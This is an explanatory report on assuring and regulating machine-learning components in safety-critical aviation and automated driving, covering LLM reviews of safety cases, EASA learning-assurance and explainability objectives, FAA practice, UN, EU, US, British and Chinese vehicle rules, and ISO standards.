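Better instructions helped every model, but the reviews were only moderately useful for the task that matters most to an authority. The models also scored the cases, and on most criteria their scores agreed no better than chance. In one case, for an infusion pump, two different goals had the same label, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence although one had it.

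All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so these ratings probably understate what language models can do now. The study also had no list of the cases' real flaws to compare the reviews with, so a review could be rated useful even if it missed the most dangerous mistake. Planting known flaws in the cases would show whether reviewers, human or model, miss them.

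Language models can also write defeaters, which someone then has to sort. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used 171 AI-generated defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had rated how well each defeater stated what was wrong, where and why. For the "why" in the cruise control case, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as expected by chance. Their agreement was moderate at best on every part.

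Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on the defeaters that the experts agreed about. Its F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, averaged 0.84 out of 1. The program could save reviewers time, but it was trained to reproduce ratings of how specific and reasonable a defeater sounds. It could therefore give a low rating to a vague defeater that points to a fatal flaw, or a high rating to a precise one that is wrong.

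### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

The developer usually writes the safety case and wants the system approved. Critics therefore argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot air duct. A safety case completed the year before should have identified this danger.

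In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand.

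Bloomfield and colleagues reply that vigorous, sceptical debate is the best defence against this bias. They recommend that developers deliberately look for defeaters and that outside evaluators raise their own. Barrett and colleagues also recommend giving external challengers the explicit task of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also proposes checking individual pieces of evidence with confirmation measures, which take into account how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a failure search finds nothing in 90% of safe cars but also finds nothing in 60% of unsafe ones. A reviewer who thought the car had a 50% chance of being safe should raise that estimate to only 60% after a clean search. A developer who considered only the 90% figure would find the result much more convincing.

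But the Nimrod already had an independent adviser. The defence company QinetiQ was supposed to check the work of BAE Systems, which had prepared most of the safety case. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Independence helps only if the challengers have the time, access and motivation to find problems.

A long list of resolved defeaters doesn't prove that the developers seriously challenged their own argument. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers record many minor doubts and leave out the serious ones. An authority can look for defeaters that forced the developer to change the system or narrow the claim. In the left-turn case, a serious challenge would have been easy to see in the record, because the developer would have had to revise or withdraw Goal 1.

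## What aviation authorities require

Under UL 4600, a car's developer proposes an acceptable crash rate. Civil aviation authorities set the target themselves, based on how bad the failure would be.

### From severity to a probability target

Early in a project, aircraft engineers rate the effects of possible failures in a functional hazard assessment. The rating determines both a probability target and a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E. For large aeroplanes, the usual values are:

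| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
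| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The figure of one in a billion comes from old accident records. The European guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, explains the reasoning. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once in every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. New designs should do no worse, so all the systems together had a budget of one such accident in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally:

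$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The guidance describes the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions as arbitrary. The target applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. If an automatic landing system added 50 catastrophic failure conditions to the original 100, and every condition only just met its target, the total would rise from 1 to 1.5 accidents per 10 million hours.

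Probability targets work well for parts that wear out, because engineers can count how often they fail. Conventional software fails because of design mistakes, and no one can test it for the 3 billion hours that the catastrophic target would take. Authorities therefore accept the DAL in place of a failure probability. The developer shows that it developed the software with the rigour the assigned level requires, and no one derives a failure rate from that level.

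A learned component doesn't fit this division, because even a carefully developed network will get some inputs wrong. Suppose a network locates the runway in camera images, and a wrong position that nobody notices would be a major failure. If the network is wrong on one approach in 1,000, and each one-hour flight includes one approach, other checks have to catch at least 99% of the errors to reduce unnoticed ones to 1 per 100,000 flight hours. The developer needs evidence about the network's error rate, those checks, and the process that produced the network.

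Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no items at Level A or B, the levels for the most critical functions. Developers also can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

The limit affects different aircraft differently. US guidance for the lightest class of aeroplane sets a target probability of one in a million for catastrophic failures and specifies only Level C, so a function that would need Level A on an airliner may not need it there.

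### The W-shaped process

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for planned activities that give confidence in a machine-learned component, its data and its training. It describes learning assurance in *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024). Issue 02 covers Level 1, where the AI assists a person, and Level 2, where it can act under a person's oversight. It does not cover Level 3, where the AI operates with little or no human intervention.

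Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing going up the right. EASA adds another V for data and learning, which makes a W. For the runway network, the process could go like this:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the component, such as how accurately it must locate the corners of the runway. They define its operating conditions (objective DA-03), set requirements for data quality and propose an architecture.
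2. They collect images, label the runways, prepare the data and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing. They then check that the data are complete and represent the intended conditions.
3. They plan the training. This includes choosing the model's architecture and performance measures, and identifying the hardware and software they will train it on.
4. They train the network and use the validation images to choose between versions.
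5. They test the chosen version on images that played no part in training, including images with noise and other disturbances.
6. They freeze the network and convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. The conversion may round the weights to save memory, so they have to show that it doesn't make the network worse.
7. They repeat the tests on the converted network and integrate it with the rest of the system.
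8. They check the verification itself, for example whether the tests really covered the data and learning requirements.
9. They verify that the finished component meets the requirements from step 1.

EASA and the car industry use different terms for operating conditions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain (OD) and uses "ODD" only for the more detailed conditions of the learned component. The OD might include "daylight", while the ODD might specify the height of the sun, the brightness of the image and how often each value occurs.

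The ODD partly substitutes for the traceability of ordinary code. Engineers can't trace a wrong corner to a line a programmer wrote, but they can check whether the image came from the conditions the developer tested.

Objective LM-04 asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the network might do on new images. For $n$ independent test images, one such limit holds with probability $1-\delta$:

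$$\text{true error} \le \text{test error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 100,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.0039, so a network that fails on 0.1% of the test images could fail on up to 0.49% of new ones. Reducing that term to 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion images. The formula for failure-free tests requires only 300,000 images, but it applies only if the network makes no mistakes. Both formulas assume that the images are independent, but successive frames from one approach are not.

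EASA also sets out which objectives apply again when a developer reuses an approved component:

- For a new onboard computer, most of the evidence about data and training carries over, but the developer has to repeat the work on implementation.
- For a new training environment, the data evidence mostly carries over, but the learning objectives apply again.
- For a new application, nearly everything applies again.

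### The nine explainability objectives

Issue 02 separates explanations for pilots and other end users from those for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 concern the second group. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example for the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List who needs explanations, with their roles and expected expertise | An assessor who knows aircraft software but not neural networks |
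| EXP-02 | State what each group needs explanations for | Finding out whether the network relies on the runway or on the grass beside it |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods | Saliency maps for a sample of images |
| EXP-04 | Design the system to indicate its confidence in each output | A 97% probability that the corners are correct |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether the inputs stay within the ODD | An alert when fog makes the image too pale |
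| EXP-06 | Monitor whether the outputs stay within performance limits | An alert when the runway's position jumps 200 metres between frames |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays high enough | An alert below 90% |
| EXP-08 | Include the monitors' results in the recorded data | A log of every alert |
| EXP-09 | Provide ways to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour later | Images and estimated positions from the whole approach |

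Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. In conventional software, the corresponding concern is code that no requirement calls for, which structural coverage addresses.

The methods EASA mentions for EXP-03 come from a 2021 project with Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft. Some explain the network as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate a part of it. Others, such as saliency maps and local approximations, explain a single output. EASA calls this material "illustrative at this point in time" because it applies mainly to image networks and will change with research. An applicant therefore can't assume that a saliency map satisfies EXP-03, and could propose another method.

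EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability: "Without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical." EXP-02 also says that explanations should support learning assurance. The two can support each other without circularity if the developer first shows that the network performs well on representative data, then uses explanations to look for problems that the tests missed, such as a network that identifies runways by the surrounding grass. EASA concedes that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough.

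Six of the nine objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-09, require warnings and records, which have little to do with the explanation methods that researchers study. These six may be more useful than the other three, because a monitor can act during the flight, when the people who use saliency maps are usually on the ground.

Monitoring has weak points. EXP-05 covers both the range and the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the ODD includes a low sun and a wet runway, but the training images rarely show them together. A monitor that checks each value separately would accept an image with a blinding reflection that the network has never learned to handle, because each value is in range. The monitor would have to check the combination to catch it. High confidence can also be misleading. If the network identifies a taxiway as the runway with 99% confidence, the EXP-07 monitor raises no alert.

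Recording serves three purposes. The airline uses the data to check that it operates the system safely, and the developer looks for signs that conditions in service have drifted from the ODD. After an accident, investigators need to establish the order of inputs and outputs and identify any breakdown in cooperation between the system and the crew. For investigations, EASA wants crashworthy onboard memory that keeps data for a long time without power. With such a record, engineers could replay the failure in a simulator and change one condition at a time. Conventional flight recorders store measurements and sound, but not the camera images needed for this replay.

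None of the nine objectives requires the applicant to prove that an explanation is faithful to the network, or to test whether assessors draw the right conclusion from it. EXP-01 comes closest to the second requirement because the applicant must state what expertise it expects of the reader. People in the capture-the-flag study often misjudged specifications, so an authority would have good reason to ask for a trial with real readers as well.

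### Evidence for a collision avoidance system

EASA tried out its guidance on several projects with industry, including a visual landing guidance system by Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system by Boeing, though it says the guidance was only partially applied. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked through another standard case in the field, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision.

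The existing system, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that is too large for many certified onboard computers. A neural network can compress the table, but it loses some information. One hybrid design, called Safety Net, saves memory while still ensuring that the compressed data are correct. The team used a version called PYCASX to show what a developer could offer for some of EASA's objectives:

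| Objective | Evidence |
|---|---|
| CO-01 and CO-02: identify the users, their goals and tasks | A description of the system from the users' point of view |
| CO-04: define how the system will operate | Scenarios, including some outside the intended conditions, and a table of the OD |
| CO-06: break the system down into functions | A diagram or list showing which functions use machine learning |
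| DA-03: define the component's ODD | A table of parameters with their ranges and distributions, linked to the OD |
| DA-06 and LM-01: describe the architecture | Groundwork on how the ODD affects the choice of inputs |

The resulting ODD was more detailed than others written for the same use. An assessor can check such a table line by line, for example by asking why it leaves out climb rates above a certain value. But a more detailed ODD can still be wrong, and the team acknowledges that its framework covers too few objectives for a complete assurance case. All the evidence in the table comes from the first steps of the W, before anyone has tested a trained network.

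The case is also easier than most. The network has to reproduce an existing table, so engineers know the correct answer for every entry, while the designers of a runway detector have no such table.

Werner and colleagues started this work because EASA sets objectives without prescribing tools or methods for meeting them. This leaves room for better methods, but an applicant may not learn until late in a project whether EASA considers its evidence sufficient.

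### From guidance to European rules

The objectives in Issue 02 are not law, but EASA can make them binding on a particular project through a special condition. For example, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) calls for the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in the concept paper.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, but it has not replaced Issue 02. The agency invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026) and still called the document "proposed" in early December on its consultation page, *More information on the concept paper consultation*. The proposal adds Level 3, including operations with no human user present, as well as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge.

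Proposed Issue 03 also introduces a "net safety benefit", according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarizes the issue's opening chapters. If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The idea has some appeal, since refusing a good collision warning system can lead to deaths. But the developer would use evidence of the benefit to justify providing less evidence of reliability, so if the benefit were overestimated, the system would be both less helpful than expected and less thoroughly checked.

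EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that the Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. The aim is to bring the Act's requirements into aviation rules so that developers don't face two unrelated systems.

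The main change for explainability is that the NPA would make it part of a general regulatory framework, whereas the objectives in Issue 02 show applicants what EASA is likely to expect. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework also covers robustness, human oversight and the mitigation of safety risks. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also show one item, interaction with AI, moving from the ethics objectives to explainability. EASA's conference paper describes explainability broadly, as information about a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, and does not map the new specifications onto EXP-01 to EXP-09.

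EASA told Halldale that the proposal would still initially restrict how critical an AI system's function can be. Safety-related systems could not keep learning in operation, but developers could retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black boxes whose processing people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for safety systems. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks from safety systems. EASA is more permissive. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when nobody can fully understand a model's internal logic.

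NPA 2025-07 contains only the generic half of the rules. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The areas in EASA's terms of reference range from aircrew licensing to air traffic management and aerodromes. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference did not include the second proposal. Until that proposal is in force, the generic requirements are not directly linked to the rules each kind of applicant must follow.

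### The joint industry standard

The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, which has a target date of 31 December 2026, is meant to give developers an agreed way to meet such requirements. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so early users may have the standard's objectives without worked examples.

The delay is understandable because the first ballot at SAE, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE then planned a second ballot for March 2026. Their August 2025 presentation describes the seventh draft, so details may have changed since.

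That draft applies only to networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. Developers still have to carry out the functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the result is Level A or B, because it only goes up to Level C for aircraft. A developer of a fully automatic landing system for airliners would therefore get little help from it.

The draft's central concept is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the runway network, this would include the software that crops and resizes each camera image. Including this software matters because a cropping error can make a good network fail.

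In the presentation, the committee describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". It also says that safety in machine learning means performance at set thresholds. These statements are consistent only if a "correct" model can still make mistakes, as long as it makes few enough. Most of the safety argument then depends on whether the system's engineers have set the right threshold, which the learning process does not determine.

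The first edition does not cover human factors or information security, but the working group is preparing separate reports on both. A later edition should cover reinforcement learning.

### The US approach

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead of a general list of objectives. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency calls for using existing certification processes wherever they work and developing new methods only where they clearly don't. Like EASA, it wants to begin with less critical functions and with "learned" systems that no longer change, leaving "learning" systems for later. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the designers.

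When a project raises a question that the rules don't answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and two coauthors, including Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, describe an issue paper for a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude. The function uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that takes too much computing power. It is at Level D because it only gives advice and the pilot decides.

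Collins first submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD
- the origin of the training data and the training procedure
- test results for accuracy and reliability

The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for aircraft equipment, so it could be useful for more than one product.

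The evidence overlaps heavily with EASA's objectives for the ODD, data and learning. The two authorities differ mostly in the order of work. EASA's applicants can see a long list of expectations before they start, but some have no proven method for meeting them. The FAA's method has gone through a real approval process, but for a function where a mistake does little harm. If the network recommends a poor altitude, the aircraft may burn more fuel, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The agreement therefore gives little indication of what the FAA would accept from a network that steers the aircraft.

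## What road vehicle authorities require

Road authorities already have to judge self-driving software. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

### Approval before sale and self-certification

The EU, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls.

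The two systems suit different kinds of evidence. An approval authority can read a safety case, question the engineers and ask for another test. A US manufacturer must determine for itself whether its car complies, so the standard needs a test that gives the same answer whoever runs it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that a federal standard must be practicable and use objective terms. A requirement that a car be "free from unreasonable risk" would be hard to turn into such a test.

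No federal standard yet covers how an automated car drives. If the car has a steering wheel, pedals and everything else the existing standards require, its manufacturer needs no federal approval for the driving software, although some states require permits.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. It adopted them twice, under two agreements:

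- Under the 1958 agreement, the rules become UN Regulation No. 185. Countries that apply it accept each other's type approvals.
- Under the 1998 agreement, the rules become a global technical regulation. Its members include the United States, Canada and China, and they don't have to accept each other's approvals. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into national law, or to give notice of why it can't.

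The parties can still block Regulation 185 after the vote. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

The rules rely on judgement more than on fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. Their main parts are:

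- **Safety target.** The system must pose no unreasonable risk. According to a proposed passage for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this means driving at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers may choose how to show this, and no single approach counts as better than the others.
- **Safety case.** Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls the manufacturer's safety case the "center of gravity" of the rules.
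- **Safety management audit.** Auditors check how the manufacturer manages safety from development through to use on the road.
- **Tests.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities judge whether each test environment is suitable, and Sidley notes that they may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. The new ISO simulation standard can help with the first of these judgements.
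- **Monitoring.** After approval, the manufacturer has to report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls "critical and significant occurrences".
- **Data recording.** The car must store safety-relevant data about the automated system.

Mutual recognition makes the first reviewer unusually important. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. If that authority overlooks the flaw in Goal 3 of the left-turn safety case, the car can go on sale in dozens of countries without anyone else having to read the argument.

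### A closer look at the EU regulation

The EU already has detailed rules of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on EU accident data, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. Aviation's old target for serious accidents caused by aircraft systems happens to be the same number, but an airliner accident usually kills many people, so the two targets don't represent the same level of safety.

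Supporting the EU figure with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, according to the formula for failure-free tests. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would take 82 years to reach that total.

The manufacturer must also show that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver in each safety-relevant scenario, so an excellent record on straight roads can't make up for dangerous left turns. This requirement is sensible, but accidents are already rare, and splitting them by scenario makes the comparison even harder to prove with crash data.

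For some scenarios, the regulation sets numerical requirements that a tester can check directly. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres per hour.

There is also a rule for turning across oncoming traffic. In principle, the oncoming driver should not have to slow down at all. In dense traffic, the car may accept a smaller gap, but the time the oncoming vehicle would need to reach the crossing point must never fall below

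$$TTC_{int} = \frac{v_c}{2\beta} + \rho,$$

where $v_c$ is the oncoming vehicle's speed, $\beta$ is a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared and $\rho$ is a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. This is just enough time for the driver to react and stop before the crossing point. At 14 metres per second, the limit is 3.8 seconds, or 54 metres.

Suppose the turning car needs three seconds to clear the lane. If the limit applies until the car has cleared it, the oncoming vehicle must be about 96 metres away when the turn begins. If the limit applies only at the start, 54 metres is enough, but an oncoming driver who accelerates at 3 metres per second squared would cover 55.5 metres in those three seconds and hit the car. The words "never falls below" support the stricter reading, but an engineer who writes the rule in STL has to choose one, and a reviewer has to notice which reading the engineer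 chose.

Manufacturers must also develop scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations that the regulation doesn't list. They may use expert analysis or traffic data, but should not limit themselves to values already in databases. The search algorithms described earlier could help, although the regulation doesn't require them.

The authority checks the evidence in several ways:

1. It reads the manufacturer's documents and uses spot checks to judge whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the car really works as described.
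2. It inspects the detailed safety analysis, which may stay at the manufacturer's premises because it contains trade secrets.
3. It has the car tested on a track and in real traffic, including with simulated faults in individual components and with objects that are hard to detect. Simulation can add to the required physical tests but can't replace them.
4. It audits the safety management system. The resulting certificate lasts for at most three years.

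The manufacturer remains responsible for the car's safety after approval.

### What manufacturers have to explain

The EU regulation uses the word "explained" often, but mostly about the design of the system:

| Subject | What the manufacturer provides | Example for the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | An explanation of what the system does and how it controls the car | How the car decides whether a gap is long enough |
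| Inputs | A list of all input variables, their working ranges and how each one affects the car's behaviour | How the measured speed of an oncoming car changes the decision |
| Software | An outline of the architecture, with the design methods and tools | A diagram of perception, prediction and planning |
| Safety measures | An explanation of how the design keeps the car safe when something goes wrong | What happens if a camera fails during the turn |
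| Recorded events | The reason for the event, "as appropriate" | Emergency braking because of an oncoming vehicle |

The requirement for inputs looks the most demanding. Taken literally, it would require a developer whose network uses high-definition images to describe the effect of two million pixels. A developer will more likely list "front camera image" as one input and describe its role in general terms, which reveals nothing about what the network has learned.

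The manufacturer must have processes to track and fix faults during development and to analyse safety-relevant incidents on the road. The requirements on documentation, safety management and data recording don't specify how deep this analysis must go. The manufacturer doesn't have to describe a group of failures with a rule, explain why a network gave a particular output, or show that such an explanation is faithful. These requirements contain no counterpart to EASA's explainability objectives.

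Some causes would also be hard to find from the recorded data. For each event, the car stores the event's type, reason, time and position, and the software version, but not camera images. Investigators may therefore know that the car braked for an oncoming vehicle but be unable to rerun the scene with a clean lens to check whether dirt on the lens was the cause.

The published summaries of the UN rules don't mention a duty to explain individual decisions or failures either, though the detailed provisions may include one. NHTSA lists the main subjects of the global technical regulation as driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring. Under the guidance, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they interpret the "competent and careful" standard, which they could do well without knowing why one of their cars crashed.

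### Great Britain, the United States and China

Great Britain is starting with general principles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport authorises automated vehicles, and a Statement of Safety Principles will guide the decision. The 2026 draft covers matters such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. The transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without these, two developers could both promise to "anticipate hazards" but submit evidence that cannot be compared.

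The US plan has the opposite emphasis. NHTSA began work on performance requirements in March 2026. In July, its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency wanted to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends. The effort follows several incidents, including Waymo's recall of thousands of robotaxis after some drove through construction zones at speed.

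Objective tests would be easier to enforce than principles, but a developer can train its software to pass a known test. A car could stop for every school bus in the test and still miss one partly hidden by a truck. The US also voted for the UN rules, but US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and it isn't obvious how a safety case, which someone has to judge, would fit into that system.

For now, most US oversight comes after deployment. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies also report crashes involving driver assistance, and NHTSA's follow-up on both kinds of report contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. Calculating a crash rate from the crash count would also require the distance driven.

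Cars without conventional controls often need an exemption from existing standards. NHTSA now attaches operating conditions to exemptions and can change those conditions as the software improves or problems appear. This resembles a proposal by Bakirtzis and colleagues to approve drones for particular uses in particular contexts.

China has gone furthest towards binding national rules. In August 2026 it announced a mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires the system to be as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). If a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to the safest possible state. China's representative told UN colleagues in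 January that the national rule builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

| | Main evidence | Who reviews it | After approval or sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Safety documents, scenario tests, safety management audit | A national type-approval authority, often with a technical service | In-service monitoring, with reports to authorities and the Commission |
| Great Britain | Evidence that the car meets the safety principles, in a form still to be settled | The Secretary of State for Transport | Monitoring and ongoing assessment against the principles |
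| United States | Planned objective tests of driving behaviour | The manufacturer | Crash reports, investigations and recalls by NHTSA |
| China | Compliance with the mandatory standard | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which controls market access | Not described in China Daily's report |

The rules also differ in which human drivers they compare the car with. The EU uses manually driven vehicles, and the accident data behind its suggested target include drunk and tired drivers. The UN and China use a careful or attentive driver. Suppose human drivers overall cause four crashes per million left turns, and careful drivers cause two. A car that causes three would be safe enough compared with drivers overall, but too dangerous compared with careful ones. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated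 Driving* that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to know what to expect from each other.

### Three ISO standards

Laws such as the EU regulation leave most engineering methods to the developer. Manufacturers commonly use ISO standards to fill this gap, and three of them matter most for automated cars. Unlike UL 4600, which centres on the safety case for the complete product, each deals with a particular source of danger:

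| Standard | Source of danger | Example in the left turn | Validation evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A camera cable breaks | Tests traced to safety requirements, deliberate faults, hardware failure rates, vehicle tests |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of a system that has no fault, and foreseeable misuse | The low sun hides a motorcycle from an intact camera | Tests of known dangerous scenarios, and varied simulations and long road tests to find unknown ones |
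| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | The training images show few motorcycles at dusk | Checks of the data, tests on separate data, robustness tests, an assurance argument for the AI component |

The EU regulation makes the same distinction as the first two standards. It calls protection against malfunctions "functional safety" and protection against dangers that arise without a fault "operational safety".

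ISO 26262 rates each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means people can hardly prevent the harm). In effect, engineers add the ratings to get an automotive safety integrity level, where 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If a fault makes a driverless car pull out in front of oncoming traffic, the injuries could be fatal, the car meets oncoming traffic on almost every trip, and nobody is at the wheel to intervene. The ratings add up to 10, so level D, the strictest, applies. For random hardware faults, level D usually means a target of less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

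Such a rate doesn't help with the motorcycle in the low sun, because nothing has broken. ISO 21448 calls a condition like low sun a triggering condition. Developers look for these conditions, test how the car handles them, and change the design or restrict its use if the risk is too high. They also have to argue that unknown dangerous scenarios are rare enough, which involves the same difficulties as estimating rare failures. A failure description suits this work because it can summarize hundreds of crashes as a triggering condition that engineers can investigate.

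ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a development process for AI components to the other two standards. It covers the data, training, testing and monitoring of a component, much like AMLAS. It does not set a universal minimum accuracy for a motorcycle detector, so the developer has to derive it from the safety requirements for the whole car.

### Whether approval leaves too much unresolved

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that EU regulators have not solved the problem that nobody can fully inspect an automated car. The article starts from Jenna Burrell's three kinds of opacity: companies keep algorithms secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and learned models are too complex even for experts to understand. Eriksson adds another source of opacity, the behaviour that emerges when a car interacts with an open environment. Even with complete access to the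 software, an engineer can't predict everything that will happen at a busy junction.

Eriksson identifies three changes in how the EU regulates vehicles:

- Limited operational design domains reduce the range of situations the car has to handle.
- Scenario tests judge the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its components.
- Road tests and surveillance after sale blur the line between testing a car and using it.

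The article concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators instead keep adjusting the rules and the technology after cars reach the market, and the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

The regulation's text supports much of this. Once the documents and audits satisfy the authority, the remaining risk is "deemed to be acceptable", which the authority decides without measuring that risk. Pedestrians at the junction have no say in the decision. But no regulator could meet the standard implied by "never resolves". Aviation authorities can't measure the rarest failures before approval either, and they too rely on monitoring in service.

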